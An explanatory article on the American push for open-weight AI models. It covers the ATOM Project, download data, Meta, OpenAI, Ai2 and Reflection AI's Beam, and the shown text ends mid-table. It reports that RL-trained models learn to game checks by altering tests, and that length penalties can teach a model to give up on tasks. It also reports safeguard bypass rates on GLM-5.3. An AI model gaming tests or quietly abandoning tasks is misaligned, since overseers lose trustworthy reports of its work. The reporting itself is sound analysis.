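# Reflection AI and the American effort to build open-weight AI models

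## What did people think American open models lacked?

Reflection AI is an American startup that raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build AI models that anyone can download. It released the first, Beam, a year later. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude can't be downloaded, and in 2025 the strongest downloadable models came from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. A group of American researchers, executives and investors thought this was a serious national weakness, and they had several different complaints. Some people objected because they think downloadable models are dangerous, and others because they distrust the motives of those asking for more of them.

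### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

A language model is in practice a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces. Training sets their values. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert (2026) sorted models by how much the developer releases. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights for anyone to download and run. The developer of a fully open model (Lambert's term is "open source") also publishes the training data and code, and usually intermediate versions, so that outsiders can study or repeat the training. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Some models fall in between, such as Nemotron, for which the chipmaker Nvidia releases much but not all of the data.

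Open models also differ in their licences. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 allows commercial use and modification without fees. A revenue-gated licence requires companies above a stated revenue to pay or sign a separate agreement. Other licences restrict particular uses or require a credit such as "Built with Llama". According to Lambert, many of these terms have never come before a court.

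Open models give users more control than closed ones. An October article in Newsroom America (2026) said open models attract researchers and businesses because they can run the models on their own machines, retrain them, combine them with others, and usually pay less. Retraining a model for a particular job is called fine-tuning, and a law firm could do it with its own documents without sending them to anyone. The developer of a closed model receives every request and can screen requests or close a customer's account, which the developer of an open model can't do once someone has their own copy of the weights.

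### How the lead passed from Llama to Qwen and DeepSeek

For about two years, the standard open-weight models were largely American. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could run several of these on the graphics processors (GPUs) they already had, and the family became their default. Mistral, a French company, was briefly the most popular supplier around the turn of 2024. Meta's Llama 3 then replaced it, and in July 2024 Llama 3 outperformed every open Chinese model.

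Alibaba's Qwen family was already catching up with Meta's Llama in downloads. Early Qwen models had about 10 million, against 60 million for Llama 2. Qwen 2.5, released in September 2024, came within 20 million of Llama 3, with both above 120 million. DeepSeek followed with V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025. Both were near the frontier and had permissive licences, while Llama's licence could require a company to get legal advice. Meta's response, Llama 4, was a disappointment when it came out in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3.

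America still led in AI overall but had lost its lead in models that people could download. Tim Fist told the House science committee in 2025 that DeepSeek's best work was level with American models from mid-2024, about eight months behind the state of the art.

### The ATOM Project

Lambert expressed the worry most fully on August 4, 2025, with a campaign called American Truly Open Models, or ATOM. He announced it in *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He reported that Chinese organisations had made all ten of the top open models on LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote, and the top three on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

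American and Chinese models each had about 300 million downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open models, but the Chinese total was growing faster. The shift toward Chinese models was larger among derived models, which are fine-tuned versions that other people upload. Qwen was the base for more than 40% of new derived models each month, while Llama's share had dropped from nearly 50% in the autumn of 2024 to 15%.

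Lambert argues that governments and philanthropists should care which models hobbyists and graduate students fine-tune because the choice affects research. Academics need models they can inspect and alter, and whoever supplies those models also shapes the tools and habits that develop around them. His best example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and is rewarded for correct ones. This was among the most active research topics of 2025, and researchers, including Americans, did most of that work on Qwen. A month earlier, in Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project*, Lambert had gone further and predicted that the next breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, would probably build on Chinese models or ideas. Download counts can't establish that, since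 they only show which models researchers use.

The proposed remedy was more computing power. The August essay proposed at least one American lab devoted to open models with 10,000 or more leading-edge GPUs and, in another passage, several clusters of that size. The ATOM Project's website now calls for "multiple labs". Lambert wanted several centres so that the effort would not depend on one, but he warned against spreading the same chips over many small projects, because none of them could then train a leading model.

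He estimated that access to 10,000 such GPUs would cost $100 million or more, Slashdot reported that August. In July he had estimated that a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek V3 would cost $100 million to $500 million over two years. Reflection's $2 billion was four times the top of that range.

The ATOM appeal had asked mainly for chips, but Dylan Patel, who signed it and runs the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, argued in November 2026 that the real shortage was talent, because most of the best people already worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, quoted the remark, agreed with it completely, and added that an organisation with billions of dollars and solid people might still fall short.

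### What the ATOM Report counts

The campaign's charts grew into a regular measurement. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), first published in April and revised in May, tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It groups them by the region where the releasing organisation has its headquarters. Its main measure is cumulative downloads from Hugging Face.

| Region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
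|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

China passed the United States in late July 2025, days before Lambert launched his campaign. Other measures also shifted toward China. The share of new derived models based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, measured in tokens, the units of text that models read and write. The gap in quality was smaller than the gap in use. Lambert and Brand's explanation is that users tend to pick whichever open model is best, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption.

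The Chinese lead in downloads comes largely from one company, Qwen, which accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. All other Chinese developers combined have roughly 200 million, far below the American total, which includes 476 million for Llama. Models under 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of all downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded as many times as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese labs put together.

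To correct for size and age, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads model m has t days after release, and C₁₀ is the number the tenth-ranked model in the same size class, b, had at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8 because it had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, compared with 500,000 for the tenth-ranked model in its class. According to Interconnects' *What I've been building*, a score above 1 means that a model is on course to join the ten most downloaded of its size.

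On this measure some American models look strong. After two months, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had about 11 times the downloads of its cutoff, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did even better, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached its cutoff. But large models need far fewer downloads than small ones for a high score, because their cutoffs are lower. By May 2026 the tenth-ranked model between 100 and 250 billion parameters had 3.5 million total downloads, compared with 39.4 million for the tenth-ranked model between 1 and 5 billion.

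Downloads are a crude measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so automated software tests that repeatedly fetch a small model inflate its total. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of employees adds only one download. Cloud companies keep their own copies, and some users, particularly in China, get models from other sites. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter within weeks of its release while barely registering in the download figures. Lambert and Brand also removed outliers from the data up to July 2025 but not from later months, so the growth rates in the table mix two methods. They reply that all their usage measures point in the same direction. That seems right on the broad question of who leads, but the counts are much less reliable for judging a single new model.

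### Four complaints in one

"America needs better open models" can mean at least four things.

One complaint was that American open models were less capable, with the best of them scoring below the best Chinese one. Independent tests can settle this if they compare models available on the same date, since a leading score may be ordinary within months.

Adoption depends on habit and convenience as well as quality. Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about 10% of new derived models long after Chinese models had overtaken them. Commercial users have also moved to Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Harvey, an American legal software company, had built its new model on Kimi K3 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, after previously relying on closed American models. But the same article cites an economist at the payments company Ramp who found that the growth of open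 models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

Another complaint was that American models were not open enough. Lambert's goal in July 2025 was a fully open model, released with its data, code and training logs, so that knowledge of how to train such systems would spread. Qwen and DeepSeek do not meet that standard either, but their advantage was simpler licences. In November 2025 Lambert's project added a list to its website showing about as many American labs releasing good open models as Chinese ones, around 20, but many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive terms. A company could build the best open-weight model in the world without resolving this complaint.

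The last complaint is that nobody outside China could be relied on to keep supplying strong models. Meta had been nearly alone among American companies in regularly releasing its best work, and by mid-2025 it was reportedly reconsidering. Lambert thought it very unlikely that Chinese models would insert weaknesses into the code they write, but he pointed out that nobody could prove they would not. He also saw a political risk. In December 2026 he said that a single cyberattack carried out with a Chinese open model might be enough to get such models withdrawn from American users. He thought that would be bad policy, but a company that had built its product on Qwen or Kimi would still have to find a replacement. Dependability is the hardest of the four to test, because one release is little evidence that there will be another.

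### Whether more open weights are desirable

The main reason to doubt that more open models would be a good thing is that nobody can recall them once their weights are released. Anthropic, which sells closed models, described this risk in September 2026, after the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. They also acknowledged that defenders could use these abilities to secure their systems. Better safeguards would help only to a limited extent, since anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests.

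More than 200 organisations had already replied in a letter of July 24, 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that closed models can also fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot see. Andrew Ng gave an example that month in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. A closed model went out of control on a company's systems, and guardrails prevented other closed models from helping the defenders, while an open model did help. This is a real drawback of guardrails, but a single incident cannot show that open weights favour defenders on balance.

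Anthropic did not sign. It said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* called this position ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The blog stayed neutral. The post expresses doubt that open weights can last, but it predicts that governments will act after the first serious harm and argues that there is little point in using political capital on a ban before then.

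Lambert's view has shifted a little. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of its hacking skill, and Lambert attacked the resulting alarm in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. By early autumn he was arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had been public all along, because GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little seemed to have changed a month later. A rush of critical software vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his position but wrote "I'm nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" undersold the turbulence ahead, and that some safety researchers had described it reasonably.

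His remaining argument rests on an expectation that well-resourced companies will use open models for defence sooner than most attackers use them for offence. If he is wrong about that, the case for stronger open models is considerably weaker, whichever country builds them. He also suspects, with "very high error bars", that closed models found most of the October vulnerabilities.

The other objection concerns the motives of those calling for open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), written four days after the letter, Yoav Artzi complained that self-interest on every side had kept the debate shallow. Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is hosting models. Academics, including Artzi, need open models for their research. Closed labs protect their valuations by opposing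 open models. Artzi, a Cornell professor, disclosed that he also works for Google DeepMind.

The point applies to ATOM as well. Its signatories include the head of Hugging Face, a research director at Nvidia and a prominent venture capitalist. Lambert had hoped to build his fully open model at Ai2, the research institute whose open models he helped make. His company signed the July letter, as did Reflection. None of this makes the download figures wrong, and Artzi accepts much of the case for openness, including privacy and a wider spread of power. But many of the people who argue that somebody should fund American models because Chinese ones lead would receive or profit from the money, which is a reason to treat that argument with care.

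Artzi's harder question is who pays for open models. Volunteers can donate the labour that open-source software needs, but somebody has to buy the hardware and electricity that training a model also takes. Some closed labs accuse open developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If they are right, Artzi argues, closed labs have largely paid for the progress of open models. He also thinks it likely that Chinese industrial policy supports the labs there, though he admits that outsiders can hardly measure by how much. The ATOM essay called on companies, philanthropies and federal agencies to fund an American equivalent, but it didn't explain how a lab that gives its models away would earn the money back.

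## What have Meta, OpenAI and Ai2 released?

Meta once had a commercial reason to give its models away. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so Meta lost little by publishing them. Meta also stood to gain, because Zuckerberg didn't want it to depend on a rival's AI the way its iPhone apps had depended for years on Apple's rules. Intelligibberish's *Meta Spent Years Championing Open-Source AI. Muse Spark Kills That Story* quotes his larger claim, that open-source AI was "the world's best shot" at spreading opportunity and security. By October 2026 Meta had models to sell, so the commercial argument no longer held.

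### Meta's retreat

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Fortune (2026) a year later described it as "widely panned as a dud". Meta had advertised a high LMArena score from a version tuned for conversation, which was not the version people could download. Critics also alleged that Llama 4's training data contained the answers to benchmark questions, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Meta denied this. Outsiders had no good way to check, because Meta had published the weights but not the data.

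Developers quickly moved to other models. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The figures include only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that no Meta model was in the top ten. Some people were certainly still running Llama.

Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI division that summer. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. It also offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In a July letter about "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta had announced Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, but had not released it. The New York Times reported that month that leaders of Meta's new AI lab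 had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead.

The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, without open weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described it as the first AI model Meta had released that way. This alarmed developers whose products ran on Llama. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

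### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta began to keep that promise four months later.

| Model | Release | Can outsiders download it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Yes, under Meta's Llama licence |
| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | No |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10, 2026 | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | Yes, since October 15, as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2, 2026 | Undecided at release |
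| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | October 12, 2026 | No |

Meta distilled Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, from a larger Muse model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommended it for people who want an assistant or coding tool on their own machine. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributed Meta's change of direction to the market, where running AI models had become expensive and companies wanted more control over the ones they used. Wang's stated reason is that he expects open models to dominate the industry and wants their centre to be in the United States, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

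Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the larger release on October 15. Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. It accepts text, images, audio and video, and can take in up to a million tokens at once. Meta built it for coding and for long, multi-step tasks that use software tools.

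Meta ran the model on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The weights take up 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits in the combined memory, but they would not fit at two bytes, a common format for training. Speed depends on the active parameters, the only ones the computers have to read for each token. Reading those 42 gigabytes at the chip's 1.2 terabytes per second takes about 35 milliseconds, so two machines taking turns could produce at most about 28 tokens a second. That is fast enough to be useful, but few people own two of these computers. Most users will reach the model through hosting companies, seven of which offered it on the first day.

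Before the release, Meta gave the model extra safety training, since a downloaded copy runs without the filters on Meta's own services. The model scored below Muse Spark 1.3, and some observers thought this training had damaged it. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, argued that it scored lower because it was the older version 1.2, and that the safety training had taken about one point off its score on the Artificial Analysis index. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, supports this and adds that the open model and version 1.3 share the same base model, so the difference between them comes from later training.

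### The Muse licence

Muse Spark Open has its own licence, which is stricter than Glimmer's. Riley (2026) describes the terms in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Developers can adapt the model and build it into their own software for free, as long as they show a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. The licence forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months.

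Lambert gives the threshold as $20 million a month, which would be twelve times Riley's figure. A fairly small hosting startup would need a deal with Meta under Riley's threshold, but only a large company would under Lambert's. Riley's version is more specific about who has to sign. The Chinese lab Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 used a threshold of $20 million a month, so Lambert may have been thinking of that licence.

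Meta's Llama licences required a separate agreement from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which in practice meant a few rival technology giants. The newer Muse terms apply instead to businesses that would earn money by running Meta's model for other people. The Muse terms could earn Meta money from an open model, and Lambert notes that other developers are seeking similar revenue-sharing deals.

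He points out that the restrictions also cover the model's outputs. A company that wants to train another model on text generated by Muse Spark Open can't be sure it's allowed to. He expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, since almost nobody complied with the similar labelling rule for Llama. A large company's lawyers may be more cautious, though, and the licence gives them more to worry about than Apache 2.0 does.

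### Does "retreat" still describe Meta's policy?

Three days before Muse Spark Open, Meta released the stronger Muse Wonder and kept it closed. Kitson, citing Bloomberg, reports that Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Money is probably another reason. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) describes the model as part of an effort to earn subscription income outside advertising. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that Meta lost nothing by giving away its best model, but that is no longer true now that subscribers pay for Wonder. On a recent podcast, he suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, which is in tension with Meta's own policy.

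Kitson suggests that European law is another motive, because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. This seems a weak explanation for the larger model, because the exemption doesn't cover models that regulators class as a systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that a frontier release is likely to be classed that way.

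"Retreat" was a fair description from April to August 2026, when Meta's only new model was closed, but it is now too strong. Wang promised in August to open Muse Spark 1.2 and did so about ten weeks after the closed version appeared, a short delay by the standards of the field. Lambert judged it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". But Meta has not returned to its 2024 policy, when anyone could download its best model on the day it came out. It now releases a small model freely and an older large one with conditions, and it sells the best one. Outsiders can depend on this arrangement only while Meta finds it useful. In early September, Meta still hadn't decided whether to release the weights of version 1.3.

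### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025, the day after Lambert launched the ATOM Project. They were its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. In January, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. When the models came out, he said he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States.

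OpenAI released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a hosting company of any size can sell access to them without making a deal with OpenAI. It did not release the training data, the training code or the base models, which are the versions from before the final stages of training.

The models are small for their ability. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. OpenAI stored most of the weights at a little over four bits each, about a quarter of the usual size, so the whole model fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has.

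In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, then one of the company's paid models. Artificial Analysis rated it the most intelligent American open model but put it behind DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which use 37 billion and 22 billion parameters per token. A small model has room for fewer facts, and OpenAI reported that on a test of questions about people, gpt-oss-120b gave false answers 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini. Chinese models kept their lead, but the release gave American companies a model that was cheap to run and legally simple to use.

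OpenAI had delayed the launch for more safety tests. In an unusual one, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to learn how dangerous someone determined to misuse it could make it. Even then it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its threshold for high risk. It might let people do slightly more in biology than existing open models did, but it did not advance the frontier much.

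This is a better test than checking whether the released model refuses harmful requests, since refusals are easy to remove. In its October announcement, Meta said that Muse Spark Open had strong safeguards and met its internal thresholds for release, but did not say whether it had run the same test. The OpenAI study's comparison with existing open models is also a weakness. If every lab releases a model because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, the danger can grow a great deal without any single release looking like a mistake. The study's conclusion also applied to the models of August 2025, and open models with much stronger hacking skills were available a year later.

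By May 23, 2026, gpt-oss-20b had 68.3 million downloads and gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million, according to Lambert and Brand. Each was the most downloaded model in its size class. The larger model had about six times as many downloads as the next in its class, an older model from Mistral. It had 19 times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model a week after release, and still had 20 times as many after six months. By spring 2026, OpenAI's few open models were getting more downloads each month than everything Mistral had published.

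According to Lambert, Western open models get far more use than Chinese models of the same size and ability, even when the Chinese ones come out first. The gpt-oss figures fit this pattern well, although the licence, the low memory requirement and the OpenAI name may each explain part of them. The figures also complicate the complaint that Americans had no open models worth using, because many people were willing to use an American model somewhat weaker than the best Chinese one, provided it ran on hardware they had.

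OpenAI has done little to build on this success among the most capable open models. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models adapted from the originals to sort content according to a written policy. A year later, it had no open model close to the best. Lambert estimated that more than 20 Chinese open models would have been ahead of the best Western one in mid-October 2026 if Meta and Reflection hadn't just announced their models.

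### Ai2's fully open models

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, has come closer than Meta or OpenAI to answering the complaint that American models are not open enough. It is a nonprofit institute in Seattle, founded in 2014 by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. On November 20, 2025, it released OLMo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 license. Along with the weights, Ai2 published the text it trained the models on, the data for the later stages of training, the code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

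Outsiders can search OLMo 3's training data to check whether it contains benchmark questions. They couldn't do this with Llama 4 when critics accused Meta of training it on benchmark answers, because the data wasn't public. Ai2 also runs a tool called OlmoTrace that matches phrases in a model's answer to documents in the training data.

Research on reinforcement learning shows why access to training data matters. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that a Qwen mathematics model gained about 21 percentage points on a standard test when it was rewarded at random, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Other families of models showed no such improvement with random rewards. One suspicion was that Qwen had seen the test questions in its original training and that almost any further training brought the answers out, but Alibaba hasn't published the data needed to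 check this. Much of the research on this kind of training used Qwen, so other researchers' results also came into doubt. Ai2 released a version of OLMo 3 for such experiments, with the test questions removed from its training data. When Ai2's researchers trained it with random rewards, its scores did not rise.

The checkpoints also let researchers take the model from partway through its training, change the data for the rest and see what difference that makes. With gpt-oss or Muse Spark Open, they can only add more training at the end, without knowing what the model learned before.

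OLMo 3 is much smaller than the leading open models, and Ai2 has never claimed that it matches them. Ai2 compared the 32-billion-parameter version with Qwen3-32B and found that it performed nearly as well after training on about a sixth as many tokens. The work took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU per hour, that comes to $2.75 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments.

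Relatively few people use Ai2's models. Lambert and Brand counted 14.8 million downloads of them between August 2025 and late March 2026, compared with 79 million for OpenAI's over roughly the same period. This is unsurprising, since most people who download a model want to use it and have no interest in its training data. Downloads are a poor guide to OLMo's value, because one laboratory that reruns part of the training may learn more from it than thousands of people who ask the model questions.

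Money is the main limit on doing the same at a larger scale. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded $152 million over five years, $77 million of it from Nvidia, to a project led by Ai2 with several university partners. That is about $30 million a year, while Lambert estimated that a fully open model on the scale of DeepSeek V3 would cost at least $50 million a year.

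## What did Reflection AI promise, and what did it deliver?

Reflection AI had far more money than Ai2 when it began working on open models. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin, its chief executive, and Ioannis Antonoglou, its chief technology officer, founded the company in March 2024. They began with tools for automating software development, including an agent called Asimov that ran on other companies' models. In October 2025 they raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion and set out to train a leading open-weight model of their own.

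### The promises of October 2025

Nvidia supplied about $800 million of the money, according to Particle News. The other investors included Sequoia, Lightspeed and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Reflection said it had secured a computing cluster and would train on tens of trillions of tokens. It planned its first release for 2026, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says the original target was early that year.

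Reflection promised open weights but would keep its datasets and full training pipeline private. It planned to earn money by selling AI systems to companies and governments, which is one answer to Artzi's question about who pays for open models. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes the likely customers as Western firms and governments that would rather not use Chinese models or aren't allowed to.

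Laskin also stressed the origin of the training data as a reason for such customers to trust Reflection, but the company keeps its datasets private, so outsiders cannot check what is in them. On its website, Reflection AI compares its approach to Linux, the open-source operating system. The comparison overstates how open Reflection is, because outsiders cannot rebuild its model the way anyone can rebuild Linux from its source code.

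### The delay

Antonoglou had hoped that Reflection would have the most powerful open-weight model in the world in early 2026, but it released no model then. In August, Reflection still had no model of its own on Hugging Face. FutureSearch's median forecast for a release was January 25, 2027, with a 10% chance of one by October 15, 2026. Reflection published the weights on October 16, about half a year behind its own schedule and three months before FutureSearch's median date.

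Reflection had announced the model, Beam, on October 5, while safety testing was still going on and only selected people from a waitlist could try it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* that Reflection considered Beam competitive with GLM-5.2 on coding and agent tasks but behind Kimi K3 in raw capability. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in July and replaced it with GLM-5.3 in August, so by Reflection's own account its first model roughly matched a Chinese model that was already out of date. Antonoglou's hope had not come true.

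### How Reflection built Beam

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 49 of the model's 52 layers each have 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. The dimensions in the report imply about 39 million parameters per expert. Together the experts hold about 493 billion parameters, nearly the whole model, but the eight chosen in each layer add up to only 15 billion across those layers. The remaining active parameters are in parts of the model that process every token.

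The first stage of training took just under four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion were distinct, because Reflection repeated its code and science text more than twice on average. Code, science and mathematics made up 59% of the mixture, which suits a model meant for programming and long technical tasks. A middle stage then raised the amount of text Beam can handle at once to a million tokens.

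Reflection's biggest bet was on reinforcement learning, which it ran for four weeks on 10,500 GB300s, slightly more than the 10,000 GPUs that the ATOM essay had called for in an American open lab. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at nearly a million tasks. The tasks included repairing software, working from a command line, solving math problems and, late in the run, searching the web. Reflection had started with several million tasks and discarded most as too easy, too hard or too unreliable to grade.

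The typical attempt took 12 minutes, but about 2% lasted more than an hour. Waiting for the slowest would have left many chips idle, so Reflection updated the model continuously, even while attempts were in progress. The drawback is that the model learned partly from the behaviour of its own earlier versions. On average, the training tokens came from five versions back.

Models trained this way also learn to cheat, for example by changing the tests meant to check their code. Reflection used a second model to examine the software and command-line solutions that passed, and gave no credit for correctness when this judge detected cheating. The researchers updated the judge's instructions as Beam found new ways to cheat.

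Some of what Beam learned carried over to tasks it had not been trained on. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between 27% and 83% of the way through the training run, although Reflection had not yet included browsing tasks.

### The penalty on long answers

Reflection wanted Beam to solve tasks with fewer tokens, so it subtracted a cost for length from the reward. In its simplest form the reward for one attempt is

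R = c − λL

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A failed attempt still pays for its length.

This can teach a model to give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success earns a reward of 1 and a 30,000-token attempt carries a penalty of 0.3. A model that succeeds one time in ten averages 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so it would score higher by writing a few words and failing. Once it succeeds six times in ten, it averages 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and trying is worthwhile.

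Antonoglou described the same problem to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. He said that a team that applies the penalty "naively" gets a model that "will just learn to not solve the task". His solution was to use a very large amount of reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to be both successful and brief.

More training is probably only part of the explanation. Reflection's method compares several attempts at the same task, and if all of them fail, the shortest gets the highest reward, so more training on such a task would make the problem worse. Reflection removed tasks that the model almost always failed, which should have made this much less common. It also trained Beam with an adjustable effort setting that limits the number of tokens, so users can ask for longer work on harder problems.

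Beam does not seem to have learned to give up. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, it solved 35% of tasks on the first attempt when the training run was 79% complete, and 41% at the end with the same effort setting. It also did better than the version from before reinforcement learning when both wrote answers of similar length. Antonoglou went further and told Marshall, "You don't give up anything." That is harder to accept because these comparisons don't include a version of Beam trained without the penalty, which might have solved more.

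### Fewer tokens and the cost of a task

Customers usually pay by the token, so a brief model can be cheaper to use even if its tokens cost more. Marshall gives an example with two hypothetical models that both fix the same bug:

- Model A charges $1 per million tokens and uses 30,000 tokens, so the fix costs 3 cents.
- Model B charges $2 per million tokens and uses 10,000 tokens, so the fix costs 2 cents.

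Nobody could calculate Beam's cost per task when the weights came out. Reflection had not set a price for its own hosted service, which was free during a public test, and partners such as Baseten were setting their prices separately. The cost per task was also unknown for Muse Spark Open. Four providers charged $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, but Meta had not published how many tokens the model needs for a task.

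Reflection said Beam matched GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with three to four times less compute. It called this an approximate comparison, not a measured cost, and estimated the compute used for each token from the number of active parameters.

That leaves out the memory needed to hold all 501 billion parameters, about 501 gigabytes at one byte each. The method also omits the work of relating each token to earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. This may understate Beam's advantage, because about five in six of its layers relate each token only to the last 512. A hosting company's costs also depend on how busy it can keep its chips, which a parameter count doesn't measure.

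Reflection's chart of scores against tokens covers GLM-5.2, two versions of Qwen 3.8 and three American models, but not Kimi K3 or anything from DeepSeek, which is known for efficient models. Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares well with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and cited an early, favourable comment from Artificial Analysis. It is also unclear which models the claimed three-to-fourfold advantage is measured against. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports it as an advantage over Western open models, which would matter less to a company choosing between Beam and a Chinese model.

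### What Reflection released and kept private

Reflection put Beam on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, so companies can sell access to it without the revenue limit or labelling rule that Meta attached to Muse Spark Open. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the other materials in the October release.

| Material | Status |
|---|---|
| Weights, including compressed versions | Released October 16, 2026 |
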